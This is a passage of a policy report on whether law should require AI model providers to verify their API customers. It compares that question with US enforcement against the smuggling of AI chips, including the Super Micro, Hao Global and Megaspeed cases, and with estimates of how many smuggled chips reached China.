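As of early December 2026, no US federal law appears to impose a general duty on companies to verify the identity of customers who buy access to their own models. Nor do the AI laws of California, New York or the European Union. OpenAI's passport checks and Anthropic's ownership rule are company policy. China has required services that generate text, images or sound to authenticate their users since January 2023, for instance by telephone number or identity card.

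Several laws come close:

| Law or proposal | What it requires | What it leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | No dealings with barred people and companies | How to find out who they are |
| Section 744.24 | A licence for chips serving restricted companies above the limit | Nearly all checks on smaller API customers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Signatories to assess and reduce serious risks | Whether vetting users is one of their measures |
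| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | Whether the framework mentions customers |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The same |
| Remote Access Security Act, pending | Nothing of providers directly; gives BIS power over remote use | Depends on any later rule |

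Sanctions law is the strictest of these rules in practice. A company can owe a civil penalty for serving a sanctioned buyer, even unknowingly, so it has a strong reason to screen names, though it chooses how thoroughly.

The EU code is voluntary. It gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, and a signatory could reasonably choose filters instead. Under the Californian law, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million if a developer's published framework promises to verify customers for its strongest model and the developer then doesn't. This may unintentionally lead lawyers to advise developers to promise less.

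Section 744.24 could affect a model provider that rents computing from a data centre. If a laboratory runs its model on rented chips in Tokyo and sells access to companies in Cambodia or Lebanon, the data centre may have to ask the laboratory how much of the computing is for those companies. To answer, the laboratory would need to know where its customers' parent companies are. This is probably the closest US law comes to requiring checks on API customers, and it matters only to a laboratory that does a lot of such business on foreign machines.

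The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). Neither that bill nor the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act requires providers to verify customers. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law before then.

### Should the law require it?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government mostly shouldn't require AI companies to verify their customers. It accepts checks when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. It objects to broad mandates, which it tests by setting out what would have to be true for one to work.

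The law would have to specify which customers need checking, and Cato doubts that anyone can usefully define "cyber-related activity". Testing a network, looking for flaws and installing routine updates might all qualify. A lab facing fines for missing a dangerous customer would report every doubtful case, and small companies might avoid security work to escape the paperwork.

Cato also thinks the government should first try tougher sentences, better-funded investigators and help for organisations with weak defences, none of which it has properly tested as an alternative. A laboratory that collected descriptions of its customers' security work would also create a privacy risk, because it would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses and who had found them. An attacker who stole the list could use it to choose targets. Researchers and journalists might also stop asking about exploits if they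 thought officials could read their questions.

Cato's main evidence comes from banking, where it says reporting rules cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service. Criminals learned to split their deposits to avoid being reported. It is even easier to spread requests over several accounts or run an open model at home, so Cato expects a mandate to "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

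Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The figure of 275 investigations covers only one agency, and it leaves out other agencies' use of the reports and any money launderers who were deterred. Tougher sentences would do little to a man in Tehran whom nobody can identify, as Microsoft found with Storm-2139. Most of Cato's alternatives require first finding out who the customer is. Cato also points out, as OpenAI did, that a defender and an attacker may send the same request, which is a reason to ask who is sending it.

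The best reply to Cato's criticism is to write a narrower law. A threshold based on rented computing power is much clearer than "cyber-related activity", because a provider can use invoices to calculate how much a customer has rented. It would apply to few customers, nearly all of them companies that can afford a lawyer. The provider wouldn't have to store anyone's requests, so it would hold no list of unrepaired weaknesses that someone could steal. Egan and Heim designed their proposal along these lines, but the US part of it is still not in place.

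This reply doesn't justify a law requiring every API customer to show a passport. Such a law would mean collecting millions of identity documents, and getting past a similar check on Claude typically cost about ten dollars. A legal duty to check customers would be easier to defend for the most dangerous models, which have hundreds of customers and for which even Cato accepts checks. It would mostly require what OpenAI and Anthropic already do, but it would also bind any competitor that preferred not to do so.

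## What enforcement has achieved for AI chips

US law has for years required companies that sell advanced AI chips to check their customers, but it doesn't require the same of model providers that sell API access. Since October 2022, chip sellers have needed a licence to send these chips to China, and anyone who deliberately evades the rule can go to prison. Prosecutors have charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of servers, but several hundred thousand chips have probably still reached China.

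### What a chip seller must check and record

Before shipping a chip, a seller must establish whether it is powerful enough to need a licence, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The seller must also check the parties against government lists, investigate red flags and keep records of the sale. The November 2026 rule restricts remote use and requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Before the rule, a seller could ship to many buyers in Malaysia or Singapore without asking the government, so the controls relied heavily on what the buyer wrote on a form.

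### Three smuggling cases

| Case | Hardware | Route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million went to China, prosecutors say | Through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, then China | One defendant has pleaded guilty and one not guilty; a third was a fugitive when charged |
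| Hao Global, a Texas company | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Front buyers and US warehouses, then China | The owner and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Greg Lui, owner of a Californian computer company | More than $300 million, prosecutors say | Malaysia and Singapore, then China | Charged in October 2026 |

The Super Micro case is by far the largest of these. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a co-founder of the server maker and a manager in its Taiwan office had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $510 million covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025.

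Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Super Micro's compliance team. It reused some of them when Commerce officials came to inspect. Security cameras recorded a broker and Ting-Wei Sun, a fixer, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant.

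The department doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious, but the size of the orders was a clue. The indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), alleges that the Southeast Asian company couldn't have stored or used so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they would need about 120 megawatts, and the seller could have checked whether the company had that much power by asking to see its electricity contract.

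In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company admitted smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice. The group moved chips through US warehouses and relabelled them under a fake company name. Federal authorities detained some of the equipment, and prosecutors allege that another defendant, Benlin Yuan, then discussed what story his company could tell to get it back.

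Lui allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. A manufacturer with billions of dollars in sales might not check an order of that size closely.

Companies have also paid large penalties, though the best-known recent ones were for technology other than AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, received a $252 million penalty for shipping $126 million of it to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the usual legal maximum for a large sale. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million. Neither case shows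 what a chip seller would pay for failing to notice that its customer was a smuggler.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. US authorities are investigating whether some of them reached China, but they don't appear to have charged anyone.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

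The main public reason to suspect Megaspeed is a Bloomberg report that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 might have been in storage or on their way to a new data centre, and Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none went to China.

The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission. If so, two parts of the department were treating Megaspeed quite differently.

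Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly understating her involvement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'*. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says it obeys the law and that Huang left in August 2025.

American officials also suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. News organisations have reported an affair between her and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who admitted being unfaithful to his wife but didn't name anyone. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that he resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. An affair would matter for buyer verification if it affected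 how Nvidia checked Megaspeed, but it isn't publicly known whether it did.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's best estimate is that smugglers had brought AI chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The best estimate would amount to about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips in known cases, discounted them for allegations that might be wrong, and scaled up for smuggling that nobody has found. Roughly:

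chips smuggled ≈ chips in known cases × share that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which is nearly a guess. Epoch AI puts that share between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. If known cases involve 250,000 chips and 80 percent of those arrived, the total is 800,000 at the median share, 2 million at 10 percent, and 250,000 at 80 percent. After further allowances for doubtful cases, this method gives a median of about 530,000.

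The second method starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave about 700,000 chips, and Epoch AI combined this estimate with the one from the first method.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
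|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the figure in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, and Epoch AI used part of the method behind that figure. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

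Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

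### Inspections abroad

No current count of the American officials who carry out checks abroad is readily available, so the budget is the best guide. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had $191 million a year for all its work, which the White House wanted to raise to $313 million. BIS had roughly $55 million a year for export enforcement, while smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made about $140 million.

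Even a small team could check a large warehouse if it sampled well. Suppose a tenth of the servers are dummies and an inspector picks 44 at random. The chance of missing every dummy is:

0.9^44 ≈ 1%

An inspector has to switch the servers on to tell genuine chips from dummies, because a sticker is weak evidence. Only a genuine chip can produce an attestation like those that protect closed weights.

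Inspectors should also arrive unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill before Congress mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the point, since the group had time to relabel its dummies before the Commerce inspection.

### Whether prosecutions deter smugglers

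It is unclear whether enforcement has reduced the smuggling of AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, so enforcement doesn't seem to have deterred smugglers. But in April 2025 the US government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. The Justice Department announced the Hao Global case in December 2025 and the Super Micro case in March 2026, too late to have much effect on those figures.

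By November 2026 the administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The maximum sentence is 20 years, but a judge in California gave one defendant in an AI chip case a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

The profits are large. Epoch AI says smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times its original price. A smuggler who buys $100 million of servers and sells them for $150 million makes $50 million, and loses $100 million if the authorities seize the goods. Leaving prison aside, he breaks even when the chance of seizure, p, satisfies:

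50 × (1 − p) = 100 × p, so p = 1/3

Epoch AI's median guess is that only a quarter of smuggling is ever detected, often after the chips have gone. If the government could also collect a fine of twice the chips' value, the chance of being caught at which smuggling breaks even would fall to one in seven, but a shell company may have no assets to collect. Deterrence probably has to come mostly from the fear of prison, which is weaker for a fixer in a country that won't extradite him.

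Policy changes may have weakened the deterrent message of enforcement. The Justice Department announced the Hao Global case on the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The Wire China notes that many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a losing proposition" and says it won't support or repair restricted chips, but many buyers evidently still think the chips are worth having. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information produces, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a fine like Applied Materials', that would be at least $25 million, enough to interest insiders such as a warehouse manager asked to store a thousand nonworking servers.

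### Location checks built into chips

A seller can roughly locate a chip from how quickly it replies, as with a server that runs closed weights. The chip signs each reply with its built-in key, so another machine can't easily answer for it. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can only delay the replies, which makes the chip seem farther away. He could cheat by extracting the chip's key and answering from Malaysia, but this is much harder than moving a sticker.

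A chip that doesn't reply to a location check may be in Shenzhen or just switched off. Inspectors would still have a short list of chips to ask about, with serial numbers and buyers' names. But the check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be.

The Chip Security Act would write something like this into law. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require some security mechanism on exported chips, and on-site audits could count as one. Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but Congress still had to pass the package.

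The industry's trade group called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require smaller, AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where their chips are, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

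### How far the comparison holds for models

| Feature | Chips | Model weights | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Every chip has a serial number | Anyone who can read the files can make another copy | The provider can count accounts and requests |
| Crossing a border | Needs freight and customs papers | Needs a pocket-sized drive or an internet connection | Requests cross borders all day |
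| Running | Needs power, space and repairs | Needs a few chips, which anyone can rent | Needs only an account |
| Signs of theft | The chip is gone | The original is still there | Unusual use, if the provider looks for it |
| Ending use | The seller can refuse support and further sales | Impossible, unless the files need a key that expires | The provider closes the account |

Chip controls can work well without working perfectly. If inspectors stop three-quarters of the smuggled chips, Chinese laboratories get only a quarter of the computing power they wanted. Stopping three-quarters of attempts to steal a model's weights doesn't limit the damage in the same way, because one successful thief gets the whole model and can share it with the others.

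Chinese engineers have reportedly already used this difference. In 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that some had carried hard drives of data to Malaysia to build models on Nvidia chips there. They reportedly planned to take the models home, which did not require moving the chips out of the data centre.

Inspections work less well for weights than for chips. An inspector can confirm that a customer's copy of the weights is where it should be, but can't rule out a second copy elsewhere. Location checks can still help with encrypted weights tied to a particular machine. If the machine stops responding quickly enough, the seller can refuse to renew its key.

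Record-keeping carries over better from chips to models. A chip seller can match a serial number to an order, and a model seller can similarly put a secret mark in each copy or log each account's requests. In both cases, the record first identifies the buyer, who may be a front. Investigators then need the buyer's records too, so the sales contract should require the buyer to provide them.

Liability for ignoring warning signs also seems worth copying, particularly for cloud companies and authorised resellers. A chip seller might see that a customer's warehouse has too little power for its servers, and an API provider might see a five-person firm sending as many requests as 500 programmers. Either customer may have a good explanation, but the seller should have to ask for it and should bear some of the blame if it doesn't. An API provider can also stop serving the firm until it answers. A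 seller of unprotected weights usually wouldn't see such warning signs, so the law could reasonably judge it only on what it checked before handing over the files.
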